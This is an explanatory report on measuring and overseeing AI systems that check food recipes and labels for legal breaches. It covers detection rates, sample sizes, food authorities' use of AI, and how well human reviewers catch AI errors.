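Even a good test result can mislead a buyer who doesn't know how common breaches are. Suppose a company has 10,000 recipes, of which 200 break a rule. A system with a detection rate of 95% catches 190 of these and misses 10. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 9,800 compliant recipes, that adds 980 flags. The share of flags that are real is then

$$\frac{190}{190 + 980} \approx 16\%$$

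Five out of six flags are therefore false alarms. Of the 8,830 recipes that passed, only 10 (0.11%) are in breach, compared with 2% of all recipes before the check. The system has reduced the number of recipes that a person needs to check from 10,000 to 1,170, provided that the company accepts the 10 misses and that people recognise the 190 real breaches among so many false alarms.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this system. It gives the right verdict on 9,010 of the 10,000 recipes, or 90%. A program that passed every recipe would be right 98% of the time but would miss every recipe that should fail.

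The share of flags that point to real breaches depends on how common breaches are where a company uses the system. RetailDetail reports that in one week in June, Belgium's food safety agency inspected more than 1,240 traders and found that 53% of labels lacked mandatory information. Inspectors may have gone where they expected problems, so this figure may not be typical of all labels. The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to 10,000 products at three breach rates, with the Belgian figure in the last row.

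| Products in breach | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real | Passed products in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 998 | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 190 | 10 | 980 | 16% | 0.11% |
| 5,300 | 5,035 | 265 | 470 | 91% | 5.9% |

In the first row, a reviewer would check more than fifty flags for each real breach. In the last row, an inspector could act on almost any flag, but about one in seventeen of the labels that passed would still be illegal.

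A developer can usually trade false alarms against misses by changing the score at which the system flags a recipe. In the example with 200 breaches, a setting with a 1% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate would produce 258 flags, 62% of them real, but it would miss 40 breaches instead of 10. Whether that is better depends on how serious the missed breaches are. Forty labels with a wrongly rounded sugar figure would be embarrassing, while a single undeclared peanut could kill someone, so a vendor should report a separate detection rate for each kind of breach.

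### How many test cases a safety claim needs

Suppose a vendor tests a system on 50 recipes with known breaches and it catches all of them. The true miss rate could still be well above zero, because 50 cases might simply not include one that the system gets wrong. If the system misses a share *p* of all breaches, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The usual convention is to rule out any miss rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

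$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a system catches all 50 breaches in a test, it may still miss about 6% of breaches in general. To support a claim that it misses no more than 1%, the vendor needs to test it on 300 breaches with no misses, and for 0.1% it needs 3,000. One miss in the 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the system catches 190 out of 200 breaches, as in the example, its true miss rate could be as high as about 8%.

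The published tests are far too small for claims of this kind. Even if ChatGPT had written 56 faultless meal plans for people with allergies, a failure rate of 5% would have remained plausible. With the four pathogen sentences in the study by Hassani and colleagues, a perfect score would have been compatible with missing more than half of all such sentences. (The exact formula gives 53%. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.)

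Only breaches count towards *n*. If 2% of recipes are in breach, a vendor's test on 10,000 recipes measures the miss rate on only about 200 of them. At that rate, assessors would have to examine about 15,000 recipes to find 300 breaches and about 150,000 to find 3,000. They would have to examine the recipes that the system passed as carefully as the ones it flagged, because otherwise they would not find the breaches it missed.

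Manufacturers can't collect enough real examples of rare hazards to measure how reliably a system detects them. If a dangerous combination of ingredients occurs in one recipe out of 10,000, finding 300 examples would take about three million recipes, which is more than any manufacturer has. The hazards that matter most may have occurred only a few times anywhere.

Developers can make up for some of the shortage by collecting old recall cases or by planting errors in compliant recipes. The FSA Science Council mentions synthetic data as one way to test systems independently before use. Artificial cases are easy to produce and can include blurred scans and blank boxes, but they contain only the mistakes that a tester thought of. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred copies of the soft drink with different amounts of benzoate mostly test the same ability, so the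 result supports, at best, a claim about benzoate in soft drinks.

The rule of three matters most for the parts of a system that learn from examples, such as the language model that reads specifications. The fixed program that adds up benzoic acid doesn't need 3,000 real breaches, because an engineer can test its code directly. A company still has to test the whole system as well as its parts.

### Trials next to human assessors

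A system that does well on collected cases may do worse in a factory. The Council wants suppliers to validate their tools on real business data, since trials may not include the variety of documents and conditions found in commercial use. Many tools also come from other industries, so their developers may never have tested them on food records.

Participants in an FSA Science Council workshop outlined a trial for cameras used to look for disease in slaughterhouses. Human inspectors would shadow the system and review its decisions, ideally for six months or more, so that the trial might include rare conditions. The system would start under supervision and gain autonomy in stages, and it would have to meet preset targets at each stage.

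A manufacturer could do much the same with recipes. The system would check each new recipe, but its result would stay hidden until an assessor had decided the case as usual. An assessor who has already seen a "pass" may check less carefully, and agreement between the two would then be weak evidence that the system is accurate. Where they disagreed, a third person would settle the case, if necessary by calling the supplier or ordering a laboratory test.

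Human assessors also make mistakes. One workshop participant pointed out that two auditors can reach different conclusions about the same factory, and several thought that AI should match or improve on current results rather than be perfect. For a fair comparison, two assessors should judge some of the same recipes independently. If they disagree on 8% of cases, a system whose judgements differ from either of theirs on 8% may be no worse than a second assessor. However, a breach that both the assessors and the system miss will count as a correct pass until a complaint or recall reveals it.

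A six-month trial at a single company would also include few breaches. If the company develops 40 recipes a month and 2% are in breach, there will be about five. A system that caught all five could still miss 45% of breaches in the long run. The same trial would include about 235 compliant recipes, enough for a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. To learn much about misses, companies would have to pool their cases. The workshop made a similar suggestion for slaughterhouses, where a central collection of anonymised images would let developers test on carcasses from more than one site. Manufacturers may be less willing to share recipes, especially unlawful ones.

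### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version tested. If the developer replaces the language model, 300 clean cases with the old model are no longer evidence of a 1% miss rate. Workshop participants wanted any material change to a system's design or training data to trigger a new validation. A company that rents a model over the internet should therefore find out whether the provider can change it without notice.

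A practical way to retest a system is to keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and run all of them after each change. Hassani and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times to allow for random variation, and a retest should likewise run each case several times. If a model misses a certain breach in one run out of ten, a single run will usually not reveal the problem. The company should also keep some cases secret from the developer, who might otherwise tune the system to pass them.

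When the law changes, the known answers have to change too. For ordinary table salt with a then-permitted amount of E 554, the correct answer was a pass in January 2014 and a breach the following month. One participant thought that developers would have to rebuild and retrain models after every update to regulations or standards. That seems excessive for a system that looks up limits in a separate table, where a specialist can replace the number. The system still has to be retested, because it might find the old clause as well as the new one. Another participant noted that interpretations change as well. If a court decided that the fruit's preservative did not count towards the drink's limit, the correct verdict would change even though the text of the regulation had not.

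### What to track in daily use

Performance can also drift even if neither the model nor the law has changed, for example because a large supplier redesigns its specification form. The Council concludes that a single validation is not enough and wants the Food Standards Agency to monitor how systems perform over time. Its suggested indicators include false-positive and false-negative rates, drift alerts, and how often users override or challenge the output. It also lists warning signs such as a decline in human checking and undocumented model updates.

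Some of these are easy to measure. A company can count false alarms if someone investigates each flag. It can also track the share of recipes that the system flags, which is 11.7% in the example with 200 breaches. If that share fell to 6% in the month after a supplier introduced a new form, the software might have started to read blank boxes as zeros.

Misses are much harder to count, because normally nobody checks the recipes that passed. Suppose the company in the example takes a random sample of 300 from its 8,830 passed recipes and has experts examine them thoroughly. The sample has a 71% chance of including none of the 10 missed breaches. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the experts would have to examine about 2,300 recipes. Planting known breaches in the daily workload is more efficient. At 25 a month, the company would have planted 300 after a year. If the system caught them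 all and had not changed in the meantime, that would be enough to support a claim that it misses no more than 1% of such breaches. The company would have to make sure that no planted recipe reached production.

Override rates are easy to log but hard to interpret. In the example, 84% of flags are false alarms, so careful reviewers should overturn about 84% of them. If reviewers overturn only 40%, the system may have improved, the recipes may have got worse, or they may have started accepting flags without checking. A second assessor could find out which by re-examining a sample of accepted flags. Workshop participants also wanted systems to record who challenges the output and how often, which would show, for instance, whether the overrides came from the whole team or from one sceptical colleague.

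## How do food authorities use AI in their own assessments?

Food authorities mostly use AI to read and sort information, and a few also use it to predict where they will find breaches. In all the examples below, a person or a laboratory still decides whether a food is unsafe or unlawful.

When an authority reviews the safety of a preservative, such as benzoic acid in soft drinks, its staff search for studies, discard the irrelevant ones and copy the doses and effects into a table. Toxicologists then judge which studies are sound and conclude how much of the substance people can safely consume each day. This reading and sorting affects the toxicologists' conclusion, since they cannot consider a study that software has wrongly discarded. Predicting that a shipment will fail a test falls between sorting and judgement, because the prediction is a conclusion about risk, but the test still settles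 whether the food breaks the law.

| Authority and tool | Status | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA (EU), screening of abstracts and data extraction | In use by 2023 | Reads and sorts |
| FSA (UK), food alerts and laboratory reports | In use | Reads and sorts |
| FSA, meat-inspection notes | Pilot | Reads and sorts |
| FSA, hygiene-rating prediction | Dropped | Predicts a rating |
| FDA (US), import sampling | In use | Predicts breaches |
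| FDA, choice of sites for short inspections | Pilot | Predicts low risk |
| FDA, staff assistant Elsa | In use | Reads, sorts and drafts |
| FDA, toxicology literature | In use | Sorts, and helps to assess toxicity |
| Italy, source of listeria | In use | Predicts meat or non-meat |
| Singapore, food news and research on pathogens | Developed, extent of use unclear | Reads and sorts |
| Ireland, emerging risks | In use | Reads and sorts |
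| Ireland, food labels and document search | Pilots | Reads and sorts |

### Screening studies at EFSA

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives scientific advice to the EU institutions and member states, which then decide what to allow. EFSA began exploring AI in 2017, and much of its AI work since then has been on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the studies on a question and select them by fixed criteria. *EFSA Roadmap to AI* (Spill, 2023), a set of slides by one of the agency's data scientists, describes a typical review that starts with 20,000 to 30,000 papers, narrows these to 200 or 300, and ends with 20 or 30.

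Reviewers reject most of the discarded papers when they read the abstracts. Screening software shortens this step. Reviewers typically sort a first batch by hand, and the software learns from their choices and ranks the remaining abstracts by how closely they resemble the ones kept. The reviewers then read from the top and stop when relevant papers have become rare. A second EFSA tool uses named entity recognition, which marks words that name a particular kind of thing, such as a chemical or an animal species, so that staff can copy them into a table.

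The slides report "savings of 50%" from the screening tool but don't explain how this was measured, or whether the figure refers to hours or abstracts. At half a minute each, 25,000 abstracts would take one person about 208 hours, so halving the work would save about 104. Researchers usually test such a claim on a finished review, where they already know which papers were relevant. They have the software rank all the papers, then count how many a reader must go through to find, say, 95% of the relevant ones.

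A time saving means little without the percentage of relevant papers found. If reviewers stop halfway and have found 95% of 250 relevant papers, they have missed 12 or 13. If the tool is equally likely to miss any relevant paper, about one of those would have been among the 25 papers remaining at the end. In practice, the missed paper may well be an unusual one, because the software ranks papers higher when they resemble those already chosen. A study that reports an unexpected effect in unfamiliar terms could rank near the bottom.

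Screening is also only one of several steps, so halving the time it takes shortens a whole assessment by less than half. EFSA wants to answer scientific questions 20% faster by the end of 2027 than in 2023. In its annual report, EFSA (2026) says it closed 610 questions in 2025, up from 550 in 2024. It attributes the increase to expert panels that had settled in after a change of members, more outsourcing, and efficiency initiatives for products such as enzymes and novel foods. It also mentions pilots of language models but does not credit them with any of the increase. In a December 2024 note to its Management Board, EFSA promised that AI tools would significantly reduce the time spent finding and summarising information, again without giving figures.

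EFSA also has to assess applicants' use of AI. According to its *Programming Document 2026-2028* (2025), companies applying for product approval increasingly use AI to generate data, design studies and prepare their dossiers. EFSA intends to audit and reproduce this work, but reproducing it could be difficult if the applicant used a language model that its provider has since changed.

### How an AI use goes live at EFSA

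Since 11 March 2026, EFSA staff have had to follow a written procedure before they start using AI in a new way. The procedure, *AI Use Case Registration and Risk Assessment* (2026), applies to each use rather than to each piece of software. A scientist who wants a language model to extract doses from toxicology studies must therefore register that use, even if colleagues already use the same model to summarise public comments. A changed version of a system can also count as new.

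The scientist first enters the proposal in a central register and suggests a risk tier from the EU's AI Act (high, limited or minimal). An internal AI and innovation board, which meets every two weeks, confirms or changes the tier and advises whether the technology suits the task.

Specialists in AI ethics and data protection then review a log of the legal and ethical risks, normally within 15 working days. They can give favourable advice, with or without conditions, or give it provisionally and review it later in the project. They can also ask for further assessments or advise against the use. Finally, a named process owner, who is in charge of the work in which staff will use the tool, must accept continuing responsibility for managing the risks. The register then lists the use as "Live".

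Naming an owner is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because software that a project team bought years ago can easily end up with nobody responsible for it. All staff can see the register, and the EU's data protection supervisor can ask for reports from it.

The procedure has gaps, though. It covers tools that EFSA pays for and provides to its staff, so a free chatbot that someone opens in a browser seems to fall outside it. It also describes the specialists' approval inconsistently. The introduction requires a positive review of the risk log, but the check before a tool goes live requires only that the specialists have reviewed the log. Taken literally, that check could pass a log with unfavourable advice, which EFSA presumably did not intend.

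A more important omission is that no registration step requires a measured error rate. The dose-extraction tool could have a complete risk log and a willing owner even if nobody had counted how often it copied the wrong dose. EFSA may ask for such tests elsewhere, for instance when a project moves into operation, but an entry marked "Live" is not evidence that the tool works well.

### Alerts, laboratory reports and inspection notes

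*Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety* (van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi, 2025), a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives the fullest description of other authorities' tools. Authorities in the UK, Italy, the United States, Singapore and Ireland supplied its case studies. The FAO did not necessarily test or validate them, so the claims of success come from the agencies that built the tools.

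The FSA runs a system called Signals, which collects food alerts from the EU, the US and elsewhere every 24 hours. It translates them into English, and a language model sorts them into food, animal feed and materials that touch food. A second model matches the products and hazards to standard lists, so that "enoki" and "golden needle mushroom" could go under one heading. Staff can then count alerts and look for trends.

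Enoki mushrooms are the FSA's main example of success. The Signals team noticed a growing number of alerts about listeria in them, although the UK had reported no outbreak. Targeted tests, which the agency arranged through port health and local authorities, found high levels of the bacterium. The software gathered and sorted the alerts, people decided the pattern deserved attention, and laboratories confirmed the contamination. The case doesn't show how many similar patterns the system has missed, or whether someone reading the alerts by hand would have noticed this one.

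The FSA also receives 40,000 laboratory results a year as written reports. It uses one of OpenAI's GPT models to turn them into tables, which staff used to do by hand. A single word can reverse a result, as in "No milk protein was detected" and "Milk protein was detected". If the model dropped the "no" from a report on a dairy-free curry, the table would show a breach that didn't exist, and the opposite error would hide a real one. An error rate of 1% would put 400 wrong entries into the tables each year. The FSA describes this danger in its case study but doesn't publish the model's error rate.

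Errors in such tables can spread to other systems. Twice a year, the FSA calculates risk scores for animal products from different countries, which inform how often officials check them at the border. The calculation contains no AI, but some of its data comes from the tools that read alerts and reports. A misread alert could therefore slightly change the number of checks on a country's meat, and examining only the formula would not reveal the error. The agency says it continuously compares its models' output with known answers to detect drift, which is the right precaution if those answers include rare and awkward cases.

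The use of AI in meat inspection is at an earlier stage. Say's *Food Standards Agency steps up use of AI* reports a minister's answer to Parliament in early 2025 about a pilot in which generative AI collates inspectors' notes from meat businesses. The aim was to make reports more uniform and to get better data than paper notes provide. This tool has a much smaller role than the disease-detecting cameras the Science Council imagined, because the inspector has already looked at the meat. It could still alter the evidence, for example by shortening "slight discolouration, probably bruising" to "discolouration". The minister gave no results from the pilot.

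Singapore and Ireland use AI for similar reading tasks. The Singapore Food Agency and Nanyang Technological University built one system that extracts products, contaminants and countries from food news, and another that collects data on pathogens from scientific papers. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland scans research, news, regulation and trade data for risks that might emerge six months to twenty years from now, and specialists check what the software finds. It has also run pilot software that reads nutrition labels and a language model that answers questions using stored documents. It keeps new tools in a test environment separate from its live work until experts have reviewed them. Van Meer and colleagues give no accuracy figures for any of these systems.

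### Predicting where to inspect

The FSA dropped its most ambitious known tool, a proof of concept built with the technology company Cognizant to predict ratings in the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme. Under the scheme, council officers inspect restaurants, takeaways and shops and give each a score from 0 to 5. The predictions were meant to let councils first visit the businesses most likely to break hygiene rules. According to the FSA's 2023 case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, a person would check the predicted rating before anyone made a decision, and officers would add their local knowledge.

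To address ethical concerns, the developers assessed risks, privacy and the effects on different groups, and used software to look for bias against businesses in poorer areas or other economic groups. The agency still decided not to put the tool into live use, "owing to multiple reasons and competing priorities". It doesn't list these reasons, but it names two limitations. Some of the organisations involved were not ready for an AI tool, and they used different methods to judge how accurate its predictions were. The second problem could easily stop a project, since a council can't decide whether a tool is good enough if its partners disagree about how to measure that. Because the tool never went live, the agency also did not fully test how a business could challenge a prediction.

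The human check would have been less likely to catch ratings that were predicted too high. An officer who visits a takeaway with a predicted rating of 1 will soon find out if the kitchen is spotless. But if the tool predicts a 5 for a filthy kitchen, the visit moves down the list, and the error may go unnoticed for months. A desk check would catch this error only if the officer already knew something about the kitchen. A council could find some of these errors by also inspecting a random sample of low-priority businesses.

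The FDA took a similar idea further for imports. Inspectors at a port may have to choose five to seven containers a day to examine or sample. The FDA trained models on more than ten years of import records, past violations and facts about the companies, such as how long they had been in business. The models estimate the probability that a sample will violate the rules, and staff can set the probability above which a supply chain is flagged. The agency chose an older kind of machine learning over deep learning partly because the older kind can show which facts raised or lowered each estimate.

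The FDA first trained each of these models on 80% of its historical data and tested it on the other 20%. If the results were good, the agency applied the model to all active foreign supply chains, set the predictions aside while inspectors sampled as usual, and later compared them with the laboratory results. Only models that passed this second test went to staff at the ports, who are free to ignore the predictions.

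The published results are harder to judge. The models were about 70% to 92% accurate, but overall accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare, and van Meer and colleagues don't report detection rates for the FDA's models. Ordinary sampling also concentrates on suspicious shipments, so it reveals little about suppliers that nobody had thought to sample. Such suppliers made up 35% of the supply chains the models flagged. Finding them may be the models' greatest benefit, but the figure alone doesn't show how many were breaking the rules.

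According to the FDA, inspectors took 184 violating samples in the fourth quarter of 2024 mainly because a model had recommended it. The agency says that these represented 47 million kg of food with a declared value of $9.1 million, and that 9.4 million people escaped harm as a result. It reached the last figure by dividing the food into 500-gram servings and assuming that 10% of servings would make someone ill:

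$$\frac{47{,}000{,}000}{0.5} \times 0.10 = 9{,}400{,}000$$

The calculation assumes that people would have eaten all of this food, that each illness would have affected a different person, and that inspectors without the model would have caught none of it. The inputs also look doubtful, because they imply that the food was worth about 19 cents a kilogram and that each sample represented 255 tonnes. The 184 violating samples are much better evidence, but measuring what the model added would require knowing how many violations the inspectors would have found without it, using the same number of samples.

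A fairer measure compares the share of violations among flagged shipments with the share in a random sample. Food Safety Magazine's *FAO, Wageningen Researchers Review Broad Range of AI Food Safety Applications* (2026) mentions a border-inspection study in which violations were up to three times as common among flagged foods as among randomly chosen ones. According to the same review of 161 papers, models trained mostly on safe samples can do well on ordinary cases but poorly on the rare dangerous ones.

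The FDA is also piloting AI that identifies low-risk facilities for shorter, one-day inspections. The pilot was announced in May, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a 2026 food and drug law conference. This use needs stronger evidence than the import model does, because a factory wrongly labeled low-risk gets a shorter inspection, at which a problem is easier to miss. When the import model wrongly flags a container, an inspector wastes some time, but the port is no worse protected than if the inspector had chosen badly without the model. Inklebarger (2026), in *FDA to hand off food inspections to states*, reported in July that the agency was separately working to shift food inspections to the states, so state officials may eventually need to know how well such tools work.

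Investigators often can't tell which food caused a listeria outbreak, so the Istituto Zooprofilattico Sperimentale, an Italian laboratory network, trained models to predict the source from the bacterium's genes. The models did well on balanced American data, but their accuracy fell sharply on Italian samples. The institute then reduced the food categories to two, meat and non-meat, and reached 85% accuracy. Italy's national reference laboratory can now use the tool for a quick first assessment. If the tool predicts meat, investigators could check meat producers before salad packers, but they would still need to test the food because about one prediction in seven is wrong.

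### Elsa, and the weighing of evidence

The FDA's staff assistant, Elsa, is a large language model that summarises documents, searches them and drafts text. The agency launched it in June 2025 for everyone from scientific reviewers to investigators. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, Al-Faruque (2025) found that some employees considered Elsa accurate and helpful, while others had received wrong answers. Later that month, the FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said the agency had taken steps to prevent hallucinations (Regulatory Focus, 2025).

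In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees said Elsa had invented studies. The commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Walsh acknowledged to CNN that Elsa, like other language models, could hallucinate. Making the tool voluntary doesn't keep invented citations out of reviews, because employees who choose to use it may miss them.

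By December 2025, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa, according to FDA data. In May 2026, the agency released version 4.0, which can analyse data, read scanned documents, search the web securely and run custom agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task (FDA, 2026). The agency also combined more than 40 sources of applications and submissions into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it so that staff no longer have to upload each document. Linking answers to the agency's files should make them easier to check than answers from a model's memory. According to the announcement, human experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output. That would require a huge amount of checking, and the agency gave no figures to show that it happens.

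Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, have since left. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that the acting commissioner still considered AI a top priority but that it was unclear who governed it across the agency. In November, the FDA announced two councils to oversee its use of AI, one for policy and one for internal operations. Under a presidential order, the FDA (2026) now calls the same technology "super intelligence" instead of AI.

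The food uses of AI listed in the FDA's November update are screening imports, finding signs of harm in reports of adverse reactions, analyzing nutrition labels, and detecting contaminants and allergens. Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA gave no timetable for fully integrating these uses. The agency says the results will inform its scientists' analysis rather than replace it.

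The FDA's AI work on toxicology comes closest to the review of food ingredients. At the May conference, Steven Musser, a senior official for food research, described using AI to help assess from published studies whether substances are more or less toxic. He said the main weakness is that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for which studies were well designed. If the 100 papers used doses far above anything people eat, or repeated the same flawed method, the three could be the better evidence. He added that answers can vary from one query to the next. According to Skadden, the FDA has built a framework that checks language models' output against the agency's own datasets, but the firm reported no results from it.

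EFSA has considered automating part of this judgement. Its 2023 slides include software to evaluate the risk of bias in studies, meaning design flaws that could distort a result. Such software could reliably find simple facts, such as whether a paper mentions assigning animals to groups at random. Deciding how much a missing detail weakens the findings is much closer to the judgement toxicologists make when they reach their conclusion.

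In Britain, the FSA's chief scientific adviser, Professor Ian Young, has also argued for using AI in risk assessment. Writing in June 2026, eight weeks into the post, he noted that some scientific committees take a long time to complete their reports, partly because they have limited support staff. He suggested that AI could help them work faster and with more confidence by gathering and synthesising evidence and checking the quality of scientific work. He also suggested that it could help spot emerging risks sooner. He acknowledged real risks and argued only for validated uses, but did not estimate how much time the agency might save.

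The argument for using AI is strongest for searching and extraction, where slow work delays decisions and a second reader can check the result against the original papers. It is weaker for synthesis, because a fluent summary can hide the choices that Musser described. The committees could test both uses on assessments they have already finished. They could give a system the original search results, hide the published opinion, and record which key studies it missed and how it weighed the others. Hiding the opinion is difficult when a model may have read it during training, so assessments completed after that training would make the fairest test.

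## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

Decision support relies on a competent person to notice when the system's output is wrong. Suppose the software reads the blank preservative box on the fruit supplier's form as zero and recommends passing the unlawful soft drink. The drink stays off the market only if the assessor finds the mistake.

The reviewer needs time to find the error. If she has three hundred recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, she has at most about a minute and a half for each, and reading a supplier's specification can take longer than that. She also needs the specification itself, because a screen that shows only "preservative: 0 mg/kg" repeats the error she is supposed to find. She needs enough skill to know that fruit preparations can contain preservatives, and enough authority to stop the launch. She also has to see real errors often enough to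 keep looking for them. If the system is wrong once in a thousand cases and she reviews fifty a day, she will see about one error every four working weeks.

### Boston's restaurant inspectors

A field study in Boston tested what happens when inspectors can overrule a system that predicts better than they do. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-week pilot from early 2016, before today's language models. The city's 20 to 30 inspectors chose which restaurants to visit, and had time to reach only 40% of those they were meant to inspect twice a year. They mainly aimed to find the restaurants most dangerous to public health. Each violation counted for one, two or five points, with five for serious risks such as insufficient refrigeration.

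Before each two-week period, the inspectors ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one added data from the review site Yelp. The city then mixed the top restaurants from all three rankings in random order and asked the inspectors to work down the list. The city told them that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not tell them that algorithms had picked those restaurants.

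| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |

The inspectors were about half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, even though the algorithms' choices had far more violations. They would have found about five more violation points for each visit moved from their own list to an algorithm's, if the unvisited restaurants were as bad as the visited ones. The researchers couldn't check that. If the inspectors skipped places they knew to be clean, the real loss was smaller.

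The inspectors had aims besides finding violations, so they may have had good reasons to depart from the list. The reason they gave most often was that it ignored travel distance, but one of the algorithms' restaurants was often closer than the one they drove to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that the inspectors favoured overdue inspections or more serious violations. The inspectors may have relied on rules of thumb. For example, they tended to pick older businesses, open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks.

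In an earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) are more cautious about blaming the inspectors. They note that inspectors may also have cared about fairness, and that both algorithms were more likely to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. Past violations also partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), adds interviews with 55 inspection departments, all of which gave their inspectors considerable freedom to choose.

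The Boston algorithms only suggested where to look, and they didn't judge whether any food was lawful. Still, the pilot shows that the authority to overrule a system can make decisions worse as well as better. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs but also overturns a share *w* of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions after the review is

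$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

The review reduces the number of errors only if

$$w < \frac{c\,e}{1-e}$$

If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, she can overturn up to about 2.6% of its correct outputs before she does more harm than good. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.5%. A more accurate system is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a food factory would gladly hold a few safe batches to stop one undercooked batch.

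### Wrong advice from a trusted system

Most concerns about human review are about the opposite failure, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest experiments come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

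| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers, who told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product, so the experiment measured trust in supposed AI advice. A usable product should also make fewer errors than the experiment's 12 in 40. Blind trust would then do less damage, but radiologists would have fewer chances to learn that the system can fail and might catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

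These results undermine a common way of estimating how many breaches a double check will miss, which is to multiply the two miss rates. Suppose a system misses 5% of breaches and an assessor working alone misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.5%, or 5 breaches in 1,000. But suppose the assessor sees the system's "pass" first and catches only 20% of the breaches it missed, about the rate of correct ratings among the inexperienced radiologists. Then 40 breaches in 1,000 will get through, eight times as many.

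The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which 223 health professionals made much better diagnoses with correct advice from a simulated system than with no advice, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than having none. The review also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. Explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. A food assessor could be misled in the same way if a system wrongly passed the soft drink and cited the European Commission's guidance on compound foods as support.

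Language models can have similar effects. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' results. The gains shrank markedly when the model gave biased answers, so the less experienced doctors also had the most to lose from its mistakes.

As in Boston, doctors in a 2024 trial benefited little from a model that did better than they did. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

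Telling reviewers to trust a system less would reduce automation bias but could worsen the problem in Boston, and telling them to trust it more would do the reverse. Reviewers need a way to tell the system's good answers from its bad ones, such as checking the original specification or using a second temperature probe.

### Does the skill fade?

A reviewer who rarely decides a case alone may also get worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics switched it off on some days as part of a trial, which let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three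 months after.

Before the clinics had AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which could significantly affect detection, according to Zhou's *Artificial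 Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before AI was introduced. A change in patients or workload might explain this, but so could chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

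Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline in a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which followed one centre for three years, with AI in half its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived maintained a higher detection rate when they worked without it, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers wrote that studies of the question differ too much in period, population and method to support definitive conclusions.

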